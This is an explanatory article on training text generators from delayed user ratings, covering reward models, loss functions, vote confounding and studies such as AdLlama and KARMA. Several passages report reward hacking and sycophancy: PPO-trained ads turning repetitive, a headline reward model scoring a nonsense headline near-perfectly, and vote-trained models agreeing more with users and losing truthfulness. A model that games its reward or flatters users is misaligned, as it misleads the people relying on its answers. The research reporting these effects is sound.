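# Training text generators on delayed user ratings

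## Ratings, rewards and three kinds of delay

A text generator is a language model that produces text in response to a prompt, such as a chatbot's reply, a summary, a suggested line of code, or a note that adds context to a social media post. Users can react to the text with a vote, a heart, a click or a return visit the next day. Each of these reactions counts as a rating, and developers can use ratings to train the generator further, to produce more of what users rate highly. This is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward rather than the correct answer. User ratings are awkward to use as rewards because most texts never receive one, and those that do may receive it hours, days or weeks later.

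### The basic loop

A language model assembles text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of $n$ tokens,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}).$$

Reinforcement learning researchers call $\pi$ the policy. For a language model, the policy is the generator, treated as a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a prompt. The generator draws each answer from this distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Training depends on this variety, because users can rate one answer above another only if the generator sometimes produces both.

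Developers then turn ratings into a reward, a number $r(x, y)$ for each answer. In the simplest scheme an upvoted answer earns 1 and every other answer earns 0. Training tries to make the average reward as large as possible, an aim that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[r(x, y)],$$

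where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of prompts. Clock time appears nowhere in this formula. An upvote that comes after three weeks adds as much to the average as one that comes after three seconds. Lateness does its damage in the data, because developers have to update the generator with whatever ratings they hold on the day.

The generator produces texts, the system collects ratings of them, and an update makes texts like the well-rated ones more probable and texts like the others less probable. The updated generator then produces the next round. Usually a second network, the reward model, learns from past ratings to predict the rating a new text would get, so that the generator can train on far more texts than people have rated. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million training episodes, each with one generated text, using at most 60,000 human labels.

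The researchers also tested whether people need to keep rating new texts during training. In one arm, people rated only texts from the original model; in the other, they kept rating the current model's texts throughout training. The two arms performed about equally at continuing a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries of articles and Reddit posts, labellers preferred the model trained on fresh ratings. The researchers wanted fresh ratings because a generator in training drifts away from the texts on which its reward model learned, which makes the reward model's predictions less dependable. Some tasks therefore don't need a continuous supply of new ratings, but harder ones may.

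### Annotators and users

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and trained a system on a reward function learned from the answers. Others had already used human feedback to teach machines simpler tasks. The 2017 method needed feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and Ziegler and colleagues applied the approach to language models two years later.

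In both experiments, paid raters answered right away. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per comparison on average. Ziegler and colleagues sent their comparisons to the labelling company Scale AI and kept at least 1,000 requests outstanding at any time. They paused training whenever the labels fell behind schedule, which is sensible when the missing labels are certain to arrive.

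Ziegler and colleagues' labellers had to pick the best of four texts, whereas a chatbot's user ordinarily sees a single reply and can choose whether to mark it. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a version of Meta's chatbot on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that a user can attach to a reply by pressing and holding it. About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one. Han and colleagues recorded every reply without a heart as a 0, so the zeros include replies that users liked but didn't mark as well as replies they disliked.

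Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, and that their judgments can differ from what ordinary users value. Ziegler and colleagues' results give this some support. Their best-rated summarization models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred these summaries even to ones written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers were checking mainly for copying, which is quick to do. An annotator working through a queue of comparisons judges what is visible in a few seconds, while a user who acts on an answer may learn a week later that it was wrong. A late rating can therefore contain information that no instant rating has, which is a reason to accept the delay.

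Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on the social network X, lies between these two arrangements. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate one another's notes, and X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposed letting language models write notes too, leaving the rating to humans and using their ratings as a training reward. By September 2026 AI writers were producing notes at scale on X. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes one of them, the Community Writer, whose training and inputs the community helps to steer. The same paper treats volunteers' attention as a critical resource, and X now filters notes so that volunteers mainly rate the most promising ones.

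A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings" until enough people have rated it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses the time a note takes to leave that status as one measure of the note's performance. The status distinguishes notes that have no verdict yet from notes judged unhelpful. An ordinary upvote counter doesn't, because it shows zero for both an answer that fifty readers disliked and one that nobody has opened.

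Some user signals arrive much faster than others. Han and colleagues list several that a chatbot's developers could use, including thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of the next prompt, and whether the user returns the next day. They define retention as being active between eight and fourteen days after first use. Citations take even longer to arrive. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses them as community feedback to train a model that predicts which of two items will have the stronger reception. The delays below are given as orders of magnitude.

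| Signal | Typical delay | What the signal attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted code suggestion, in an editor such as Cursor | Seconds | One suggestion |
| Heart or thumbs up in a chat | Seconds to minutes | One message |
| Tone of the user's next prompt | Seconds to minutes | The conversation so far |
| Return the next day | A day | The previous day's use |
| Vote on a published answer or note | Hours to days | One text |
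| Retention | One to two weeks | Everything the user has seen |
| Citations | Months to years | One paper |

Delayed signals are often vague about which text they refer to, but not always. A vote on a published answer can arrive days late and still refer to exactly one text. Retention is both late and vague. Han and colleagues warn that such very long-term signals, and signals unrelated to any particular reply, can be much harder to model than heart reactions.

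### Credit assignment

In reinforcement learning, the credit assignment problem for a text generator is working out which earlier output, message or word a later rating should make more or less likely. Marvin Minsky described the general problem in 1961. A program that wins a game of chess has made a vast number of internal decisions, and the win alone does not show which of them contributed to it.

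Richard Sutton wrote his doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), on the problem. Temporal credit assignment means working out which decision in a sequence brought about the result. It differs from structural credit assignment, which means working out which parts inside the learning system were responsible for a given decision. Ratings of text raise the temporal problem. In *The Challenge of Reinforcement Learning* (1992), Sutton named trial-and-error search and delayed reward as the two most important distinguishing features of reinforcement learning.

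More recently, *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defined the problem as learning, from a finite amount of experience, how much an action influences an outcome. The survey adds that researchers still have no settled mathematical account of what credit is. They usually use the action value instead, which for a text generator is the average reward to expect if it produces a certain word at a certain point and then carries on as usual. An action can have a high value but little influence. If a question is so popular that any reasonable answer gets an upvote, every word in such an answer has a high value, even though the choice of words made almost no difference. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the general difficulty as telling lucky outcomes from those that good decisions caused, and say that late, noisy feedback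 makes it worse.

### Three kinds of delay

"Delayed reward" covers three separate problems in the training of text generators, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

Readers rate an answer after its last word, so this delay is measured in tokens. Even an immediate vote is a single number for what may be several hundred tokens, and it contains no information about which of them mattered. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate this structure with a toy problem in which the first choice settles the outcome but the reward appears only at the end, after further choices that change nothing. Similarly, an answer's opening sentence can misread the question, so that everything after it is competently written but on the wrong subject.

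The obvious response is to split the reward equally among the tokens. Minsky considered this for a task involving a million decisions, where each would receive a millionth of the credit, and thought it would work only if the decisions were largely independent of one another. He cited an early program that tried to learn to write 64-instruction computer programs by reinforcing individual instructions after each success. It learned some very simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than chance would have. Minsky thought this was because credit for a working program belongs to groups of instructions acting together. Words are hardly more independent than instructions, since a single "not" can reverse the value of the sentence around it.

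In a conversation, the rating may also come several messages late. A user might ask for help with a cover letter, get a good draft in the second reply, spend six more messages on small changes and then put a heart on the farewell. Han and colleagues found that users often gave hearts this way, to end a conversation warmly. Their training data attached each heart to the message that received it, with up to ten turns of the conversation as context. If the second reply earned the heart, the reward went to the wrong message. Credit is also hard to assign because each reply changes what the user writes next, so a clumsy answer that prompts a useful clarification may help more than a smooth one that doesn't.

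The remaining problem is calendar time. A rating can arrive days after an answer is published, so an unrated answer may still receive an upvote or may never receive one, and nothing marks when to stop waiting. Chess does not have this problem because every finished game has a result.

The generator changes while the team waits for ratings. Han and colleagues needed one to two days on 256 processors for one round of reinforcement learning, but their retention measure is complete only fourteen days after a user's first visit. Ignoring time for testing and release, a team that trained continuously could replace its model at least seven times before it knew whether today's new users had stayed. The ratings would then be for texts that the current model might no longer produce.

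These two effects of calendar delay conflict. If a site waits longer before it trains, fewer unrated answers are wrongly counted as zeros, because late ratings have had time to arrive, but the model that wrote the answers is further out of date. Changing the wait does not help to show which word or message earned the rating.

### A running example

Suppose a site publishes 1,000 generated answers a day, each in reply to a single question. Readers can upvote an answer. Of all the answers, 4% eventually get an upvote and 96% never do. Among the 4%, the wait $T$ between publication and upvote follows an exponential distribution with a mean of two days, so the probability that an answer which will get an upvote is still waiting after $t$ days is

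$$P(T > t \mid \text{upvote eventually}) = e^{-t/2}.$$

Because an exponential wait is memoryless, an answer that will get an upvote but hasn't yet has an expected further wait of two days, whether the site published it this morning or last week. The site's database records each answer's age and whether an upvote has arrived, but not which of the unrated answers belong to the 4%.

The example simplifies by counting at most one upvote per answer, so the reward is 0 or 1. It assumes that the wait for a vote is unrelated to the answer's quality, although on a real site a very good answer may well get its vote sooner. It also ignores that votes may slow down overnight. The 4% is an average over answers with different chances of an upvote, and the generator has to learn those differences from the votes. Because each answer stands alone, it is clear which message a vote refers to, but not which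 words earned it, or whether an answer without a vote has failed or its vote is only delayed.

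## How user ratings become a reward function

On the example site, an upvote takes two days to arrive on average, but the site already has records of thousands of older answers and their votes. A reward model trained on these records can score a new answer in a fraction of a second, which makes it the first remedy for delay. The votes it learns from also took days to arrive, but that wait happens before the generator's training starts and isn't repeated at every update.

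### From a log to a score

The raw material is a log with one row per published text: the prompt, the text, the time of publication, and whether and when a rating came. The developers first set aside the rows that are too young. On the example site, only $e^{-7}$, or about 0.1%, of the eventual upvotes are still to come after fourteen days, so older rows have mature labels. Ninety days of answers minus the latest fourteen leaves 76,000 rows, of which about 3,040 have an upvote. (Using the younger rows as well takes a statistical correction for votes that may yet arrive.)

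The developers then turn each rating into a label. The example site's labels are already 0 or 1, but vote counts are harder to convert because a dull comment in a huge community can collect more votes than a good one in a small community. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) addressed this on Reddit, which is divided into topic communities called subreddits, by reducing each comment's votes to positive or negative. This discards the difference between 5 votes and 5,000 but makes the labels comparable across subreddits.

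The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced. The new layer outputs a single number instead of a probability for every possible next token. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the resulting network as a map from a prompt and an output to a scalar score. Because the network has already been trained on language, a few thousand upvotes may be enough to adjust it, though they could never teach it English from scratch. *Interactor* (2026), a system that writes descriptions for search advertisements, uses a reward model of this type, made by adding a click-or-no-click layer to a small pretrained model and training it on users' click logs.

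Before using the model, the developers test it on rows it has not seen, which should be later than the training rows. Dubach's *Social Media Success Prediction* trained a model to predict from titles which posts would do well on Hacker News, a technology news site where users vote on links. Random splits inflated the results because similar stories landed in both the training set and the test set. In the reported evaluation, 62% of the posts in the top-scored tenth reached 100 points, about 1.9 times the rate for posts picked at random. Corbitt's *Using Reinforcement Learning and $4.80 of GPU Time* trained a Hacker News model on the web address, date and content of 114,000 stories, as well as their titles.

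A common summary of such tests is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The click model in *Interactor* has an AUC above 0.7, which is typical of models that predict reactions to text.

### Two losses

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's predictions fit the data. Most reward models built from user ratings use either binary cross-entropy or the Bradley-Terry loss.

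Binary cross-entropy suits a yes-or-no label. The model gives each answer a score $s(x, y)$, which can be any number, and the logistic function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1 + e^{-s})$ converts the score to a probability $p$. With $z = 1$ for a rated answer and $z = 0$ for an unrated one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}} = -\left[\,z \log p + (1 - z)\log(1 - p)\,\right].$$

A model that predicts a 4% chance of an upvote has a loss of 3.22 if the upvote comes and 0.04 if it doesn't. Over many answers with the same true upvote probability $q$, the average loss is smallest when the predicted probability $p$ equals $q$, so with enough data the prediction approaches the true rate. The score $s$ is then the log odds of an upvote, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$.

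The Bradley-Terry loss works on pairs of answers to the same prompt. It assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big).$$

Writing $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

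Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and an answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these chances unchanged, so the scores don't show whether an answer is good in absolute terms. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used this kind of model with paid labellers, who chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The reward model learned the log odds of their choice, and its output became the reward.

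Cross-entropy is the better choice when each prompt has only one answer, as on the example site. It also produces a probability, which a developer needs to weigh an expected upvote against any drawbacks. Pairs are better when several texts appeared under the same conditions and the aim is to rank them. But when upvotes are rare, most pairs don't show which answer is better. If two answers each have a 4% chance of an upvote, fewer than 8% of such pairs contain exactly one upvoted answer.

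### Correcting for rare ratings

When ratings are very rare, nearly every row in the log has the label 0, and training on all of them takes a lot of time for little improvement. Developers therefore often keep every rated text and only a random sample of the unrated ones. This distorts the probabilities that a cross-entropy model learns, but developers can correct the distortion exactly.

Suppose that 0.1% of texts get a rating, about the share of Meta's chatbot messages that received a heart. A million texts then include 1,000 rated and 999,000 unrated ones. To raise the rated share to 10%, the developers keep all 1,000 rated texts and 9,000 of the others, which is one in 111. The odds of a rating were 1 to 999 in the log and are 1 to 9 in the training data, so the resampling has inflated them 111 times. If $k$ is the share of unrated texts kept, here $1/111$, the true odds are the model's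 odds multiplied by $k$, and the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{true}} = s_{\text{model}} + \log k = s_{\text{model}} - 4.71.$$

| Model's probability after resampling | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

The correction subtracts the same amount from every score, so it never changes how texts rank. A generator that trains on the log odds can therefore skip it, but one that trains on the probability needs it. Without the correction, the text in the bottom row appears 1.8 times as valuable as the one above it, when it is really about 8.4 times as valuable. The size of the correction depends on how rare ratings are. On the example site, where 4% of answers are upvoted, even a training set split evenly between upvoted and other answers inflates the odds only 24 times.

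Developers can check the model by comparing its predictions with outcomes. In *Interactor*, the average predicted click rate was 1.04 times the true rate, but an average can be accurate even when individual predictions are not, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. A stricter check groups texts by predicted probability and measures the gap between predicted and observed rates in each group. Dubach reduced the average gap from 0.089 to 0.043 by fitting a curve that maps the model's scores to the observed rates.

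### Votes depend on more than the text

A reward model learns whatever predicts the rating, and much of that has nothing to do with the words. If a well-known author happens to write in short sentences, the model may learn to reward short sentences when readers were voting for the author. Statisticians call this confounding. It matters more for generating text than for forecasting ratings, because the generator will learn to write short sentences but won't get the votes that came from the author's reputation.

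A post's position on the page has a large effect on how users respond to it. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) compared Hacker News stories that had entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Whether such a story first appeared on page one or page two depended mostly on what else was in the ranking at that moment. Stories that started on page one ended with a median of 35 points, against 5 for page two and 4 for page three. In *Consumers and Curators*, Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017) recorded everything that 309 Reddit volunteers clicked on for a year, and found them about four times as likely to interact with the top post in a list as with the tenth. For 73% of the posts they rated, the volunteers voted without first opening the post or its comments, so a model trained on such votes learns mainly what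 makes a good headline.

Earlier votes also influence later ones. In a randomized experiment on a social news site, Muchnik and colleagues, in *Social Influence Bias*, found that an artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Users tended to correct an artificial downvote. The author's standing matters too, though less than one might expect. Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2025), in *The Language of Approval*, analysed 11 million Reddit posts and estimated that newcomers had about 6% lower odds of a high score. Wording also affected the votes, with each standard deviation of readability raising the odds by about 40%.

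One remedy is to estimate the outside influences and remove them. Stoddard recorded votes every ten minutes and modelled the number that story $i$ received in interval $t$ as a random count with mean $\exp(p_i^t + q_i)$, where $p_i^t$ is the effect of the story's position at the time and $q_i$ is the story's own appeal. The model can separate the two terms because stories move up and down the page, so the same story is observed in different positions. Stoddard also added terms for the story's age and its visible score. After this correction, popularity on both sites followed appeal more closely than earlier experiments had suggested, so votes are distorted but still informative. However, this approach can remove only influences that have been measured. Goyal and colleagues, who adjusted for the author's history, the community and the time of posting, likewise had to assume that no unmeasured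 factor affected both the wording and the votes.

### Comparing texts that differ only in wording

Pairs offer a way to remove influences without measuring them. Suppose that the log odds of an upvote are the sum of a part $a$ for the circumstances, such as the audience, the hour and the author, and a part $r(y)$ for the text. If two texts appear in the same circumstances and exactly one of them gets an upvote, the probability that it is $y_1$ is

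$$\frac{e^{a + r(y_1)}}{e^{a + r(y_1)} + e^{a + r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big).$$

The circumstances $a$ cancel, which leaves the Bradley-Terry formula. The developers need to know only that both texts share $a$, not what it contains.

*The effect of wording on message propagation* (Tan, Lee and Pang, 2014) compares tweets in which the same Twitter user posted the same link twice in different words. Tan, Lee and Pang collected 11,404 such pairs, each posted within twelve hours of each other by a user with more than 5,000 followers. To choose these limits, they looked at pairs of identical tweets, whose retweet counts should match if only wording matters, and used the conditions in which the counts came closest to matching.

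They then trained one classifier on these pairs and another on the 10,000 most and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in a general collection. The second classifier was 98.8% accurate at telling popular tweets from unpopular ones, but it picked the more successful of two wordings of the same message only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. The classifier trained on pairs reached about 66%, and people averaged 61% on a separate sample. A reward model can therefore score very well in testing and still be poor at judging wording, which is the only thing a generator controls.

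Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the same idea to Reddit on a much larger scale in *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*. They trained their model, DialogRPT, on 133 million pairs, most of them pairs of human comments. The two comments in such a pair replied to the same parent, appeared within an hour of each other and differed in votes or replies by a minimum margin. DialogRPT picked the comment with more votes 68.3% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a simple method that averaged the past success of individual words. These pairs are less closely matched than Tan and colleagues' because the comments have different authors and make different points, and the earlier comment may still benefit from being posted first.

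DialogRPT also had a problem with machine-written text. When Gao and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of generated replies, the models that predicted votes and replies matched their choices 62.9% of the time. Agreement rose to 79.2% when the researchers multiplied the scores by a second model's estimate of how human the reply looked. The feedback models had been trained on human-written comments, nearly all of them coherent, so they had learned little about how generated replies can go wrong.

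### AdLlama

The largest published test of a generator trained on user reactions comes from advertising. Meta offers advertisers a tool that suggests variations of an ad's text, which they can use, edit or ignore. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama for this tool, using what they call reinforcement learning with performance feedback. The reward comes from the ads' measured performance, here the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks divided by the number of times Facebook showed the ad.

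Click-through rates depend heavily on an ad's image, its audience and what it sells. The researchers avoided most of this confounding by comparing versions of the same ad that differed only in body text. These came from an older Meta feature that lets advertisers try several human-written texts in one ad. The researchers kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. They built about seven million pairs and labeled the text with the higher click-through rate in each pair as the winner.

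They trained one reward model on the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and another (pointwise) model to predict each text's click-through rate directly. The pointwise model was worse at ordering similar texts, so they used the pairwise one, but even that chose the better text in only about 57% of new pairs. Some of the shortfall must come from noise in the labels. If two ads have true click-through rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, chance alone would put the worse ad ahead nearly three times in ten after 2,000 showings each. Clicks arrive within seconds, but a usable click-through rate requires thousands of showings, which take longer to collect for ads with small audiences.

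The generator started as a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 Chat that had learned to imitate curated ads. The researchers then trained it with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x, y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x),\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) - \alpha\,\mathrm{length}(y)\,\big].$$

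Here $r$ is the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the generator's distribution over texts has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The last term counts tokens, because training otherwise made the ads too long. The weights $\beta$ and $\alpha$ control how strongly each is penalized. PPO reliably raised the score, but after some number of steps the ads became repetitive or irrelevant. The researchers chose a version from before this point, using a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgments.

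Xu, Wu and colleagues had run into the same failure earlier, in *Clickbait?* (2019), when they trained a headline generator using rewards from a model that had learned to recognize headlines with many comments. That model gave a score of 0.99996 out of 1 to a headline that ended in "this message message pity introduction".

Jiang and colleagues tested AdLlama for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, on 34,849 advertisers in the United States. A random half got AdLlama, and the rest got a model trained only to imitate ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7% in relative terms, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. The test shows an improvement, but its size is uncertain because the standard error implies a 95% interval from just under 1% to about 13%.

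The same advertisers created 18.5% more variations of their ads, but not more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. It also complicates the main result, because Meta's delivery system shows better-performing variations more often, and more variations give it more to choose from. Part of the 6.7% may come from this wider choice. Clicks also don't always lead to sales. The researchers would have preferred to use purchases, but these were too rare to give a clear signal. AdLlama also learned from a single batch of old data and never trained on the results of its own ads.

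### What a weak reward model is good for

A reward model that is right 57% of the time can improve a generator because training averages over many texts, so a small but consistent bias towards better wording adds up. It is much less reliable for a single choice. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026), in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, used a Bradley-Terry model to guide the writing of promotional messages at Meta. They trained it only on comparisons within the same experiment, because raw rates from different campaigns are not comparable.

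A language model wrote five variants of a message, a reward model ranked them, and the language model was given the ranking and wrote five more. Human reviewers assessed the best texts from many such runs, and a live email test then compared 40 of these texts with 10 written by people. The text that the reward model ranked highest finished 43rd out of 50. Yet the top six all came from the process guided by the reward model, and the best of them had an open rate 45.1% higher than the best human text.

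That figure makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the best of 40 attempts will tend to beat the best of 10 even if the two groups are equally good. The test also included no texts that the language model wrote without guidance. The evidence for the guidance comes from a separate offline check, in which one round improved the texts according to a second reward model trained on other experiments, but further rounds undid some of the gain. In the live test, the reward model's top 30 included five of the six texts that beat every human-written one, but its top 10 included none of them, so Lee and colleagues recommend using the reward model to fill a shortlist and real users to choose from it. Testing the shortlist on users brings back some of the waiting, and they warn that this approach may not suit outcomes that arrive with a long lag.

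### KARMA

Advertisers who test several texts in one ad produce unusually clean data. In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) worked with the messier kind that most sites have, using Reddit karma, the net votes a post or comment receives. They took about 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits and labelled a comment as rewarding if its karma was at least 40% of its parent comment's. This adjusts for the size of the community, but not for timing or the author's reputation.

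The reward model was a one-billion-parameter Llama model trained with cross-entropy. Its input included the original post, the parent comment, some competing replies and the comment to be scored, but not the subreddit, the author or the time. On new comments, its accuracy was 70.8% and its AUC was 0.750. Scott and Roberts then used the reward model's predicted probability as the reward for training six language models with PPO. They trained each model twice, once with prompts from a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations and once with Reddit conversations.

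The researchers expected the reward to teach the models to judge what suits a conversation, and tested this with humour recognition and sentiment classification. With the ordinary prompts, humour scores rose in all six models and sentiment scores in five. The humour gains were small, and no model scored above 0.54 after training. Toxicity also fell in five models. With Reddit prompts, it fell in three and rose in three, which suggests that the models picked up some of the site's habits from the prompts rather than the reward.

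Scott and Roberts trained a second reward model that took the subreddit and posting time as additional inputs. It predicted karma better, with an AUC of 0.772, but the generators trained on it were mostly worse. Training with the original reward model had made a one-billion-parameter Falcon model less toxic and less likely to agree with whatever the user believed. Training with the better predictor made it more toxic and more likely to agree than it was before any training. The researchers' explanation is that the reward model relies on the subreddit and the hour, which predict karma without any understanding of the conversation, and so learns less about the text. They tried this on only two generators, and on the other, a Pythia model, the better predictor gave lower toxicity, so the result is only suggestive. It is still consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that accuracy at predicting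 votes is a poor guide to whether a reward model has learned anything about wording. In principle, including the subreddit could even help, by accounting for the votes that come from the audience so that the rest of the score reflects the text, but adding it as an input evidently does not guarantee this.

The clearest decline was in factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, all six models got worse after training with ordinary prompts. With Reddit prompts, the three Pythia models improved and the other three got worse, although Scott and Roberts describe the decline as consistent across all conditions. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only slightly, so the models had probably retained their knowledge. The models trained on ordinary prompts never saw a Reddit comment, so the reward is the most likely cause of the decline. Readers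 who vote without checking a claim upvote confident errors as well as correct answers, so a reward model trained on their votes can't learn to distinguish the two.

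## How a learned reward steers a text generator

A reward model only scores texts, so developers have to connect it to the generator to get better answers. Methods for doing this range from leaving the generator untouched to retraining it thousands of times. They also differ in whether they need comparisons or can use single votes, and in whether they need votes on the current model's answers or can learn from an old log.

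Suppose a reader asks the example site how to stop a tap dripping, and the generator has only three possible answers. It writes a plain paragraph 60% of the time, a numbered list 30% of the time, and a confident answer that opens with a joke 10% of the time. The reward model predicts upvote chances of 2%, 5% and 13% for these answers. Weighted by how often the generator writes each one, the chances average 4%, the site's usual rate. Their log odds are about 1 apart, so the scores are about 0, 1 and 2 when measured from the plain paragraph.

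### Choosing the best of several samples

In best-of-n sampling, the site draws $n$ answers to each question, scores them and publishes the highest-scoring one. With four draws, it publishes the joke answer whenever at least one draw produces it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.9^4$, or 34%. It publishes the list 53% of the time and the plain paragraph 13% of the time. The predicted upvote rate rises from 4% to 7.4%, although the generator has not changed.

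The usual measure of such a shift is the KL divergence, which appeared as a penalty in AdLlama's training. Let $m_\pi(x, y)$ be the multiple by which a text has become more probable, that is, its probability under the new distribution $\pi$ divided by its probability under the original $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The divergence is the average log of this multiple,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log m_\pi(x, y),$$

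and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the tap question the shift is 0.52 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the shift can never exceed

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 3.62 for $n = 100$. Earlier papers had treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues refuted that with a generator that has two equally likely outputs, whose shift stays below $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ becomes. The formula is close to exact when the same text hardly ever turns up twice among the $n$ samples, as with most long answers.

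A small shift is desirable because the generator keeps most of its original abilities. Best-of-$n$ can improve reward model scores a lot with only a small shift. The best of $n$ samples outscores a single fresh sample with probability up to $n/(n+1)$, or 80% for four samples. But users will prefer the selected sample much less often than the reward model does if that model is weak, as those trained on clicks and votes tend to be.

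Best-of-n depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so that model can be trained on single votes or on pairs, and on a log of any age. When enough late votes have arrived to train a better reward model, the site can use it on the next question without retraining the generator. The drawback is that the generator must write $n$ answers for each one published. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which take extra computation on each query.

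### Fine-tuning on the best samples

Developers can avoid generating and scoring several answers to every question by training the generator to write the kind of answer that would be selected. They collect prompts, draw several answers to each from the current generator, keep the answers with the highest scores, and fine-tune the generator to imitate them. This method is called rejection sampling, and Lambert describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented in the field.

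Selecting the best answers to each prompt produces different training data from selecting the best answers overall. In one of Lambert's examples, five prompts have four answers each, and the best scores per prompt are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives one training example per prompt. Keeping the five best answers overall drops the fifth prompt and takes two answers to the third. On a site where some questions attract votes whatever the answer, the second rule would mostly select answers to popular questions, so choosing within each prompt is safer. As a control, Lambert suggests fine-tuning a second copy of the model on randomly chosen answers. If the copy trained on high-scoring answers is no better, the reward model isn't helping.

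A site can also leave out the reward model and fine-tune on the answers that users upvoted. The generator then approaches the distribution

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(\text{upvote} \mid x, y).$$

If the predicted chances are right, upvoted answers to the tap question are 30% plain paragraphs, 37.5% lists and 32.5% jokes, and a generator that imitates them has an upvote rate of 6.7%.

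Late votes do little harm in this version. A vote that hasn't arrived yet leaves the site with one fewer training example, but it doesn't add a wrong one. On the example site, the wait is unrelated to quality, so the upvotes received so far are a fair sample of all that will eventually arrive. But the method wastes data, because it ignores the 96% of answers without an upvote. And if the upvoted answers came from an older model, imitating them makes the generator write more like that model again.

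### Asking for a high score

Low-rated answers can also be useful for training if the input includes each answer's score. The generator learns what answers with high, middling and low scores look like, and developers then put a high score in the input when generating new text.

In *Quark* (2022), Lu, Welleck and colleagues sampled texts from a model, sorted them by reward into equal-sized groups, and put a special token in front of each prompt to mark the group. They trained the model on all the groups with the standard language-modelling loss and a KL penalty, then sampled new texts with the top group's token, added them to the pool and repeated the process. GPT-2 originally produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts. Training with *Quark* reduced this to 3.5%, compared with 4.4% for PPO, the algorithm later used for AdLlama. In *KTO* (2024), Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues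 tested a simpler version, training models once on fixed data with a single token marking each text as good or bad. At 13 billion parameters and above, these models were significantly worse than ones trained with methods such as DPO, described below.

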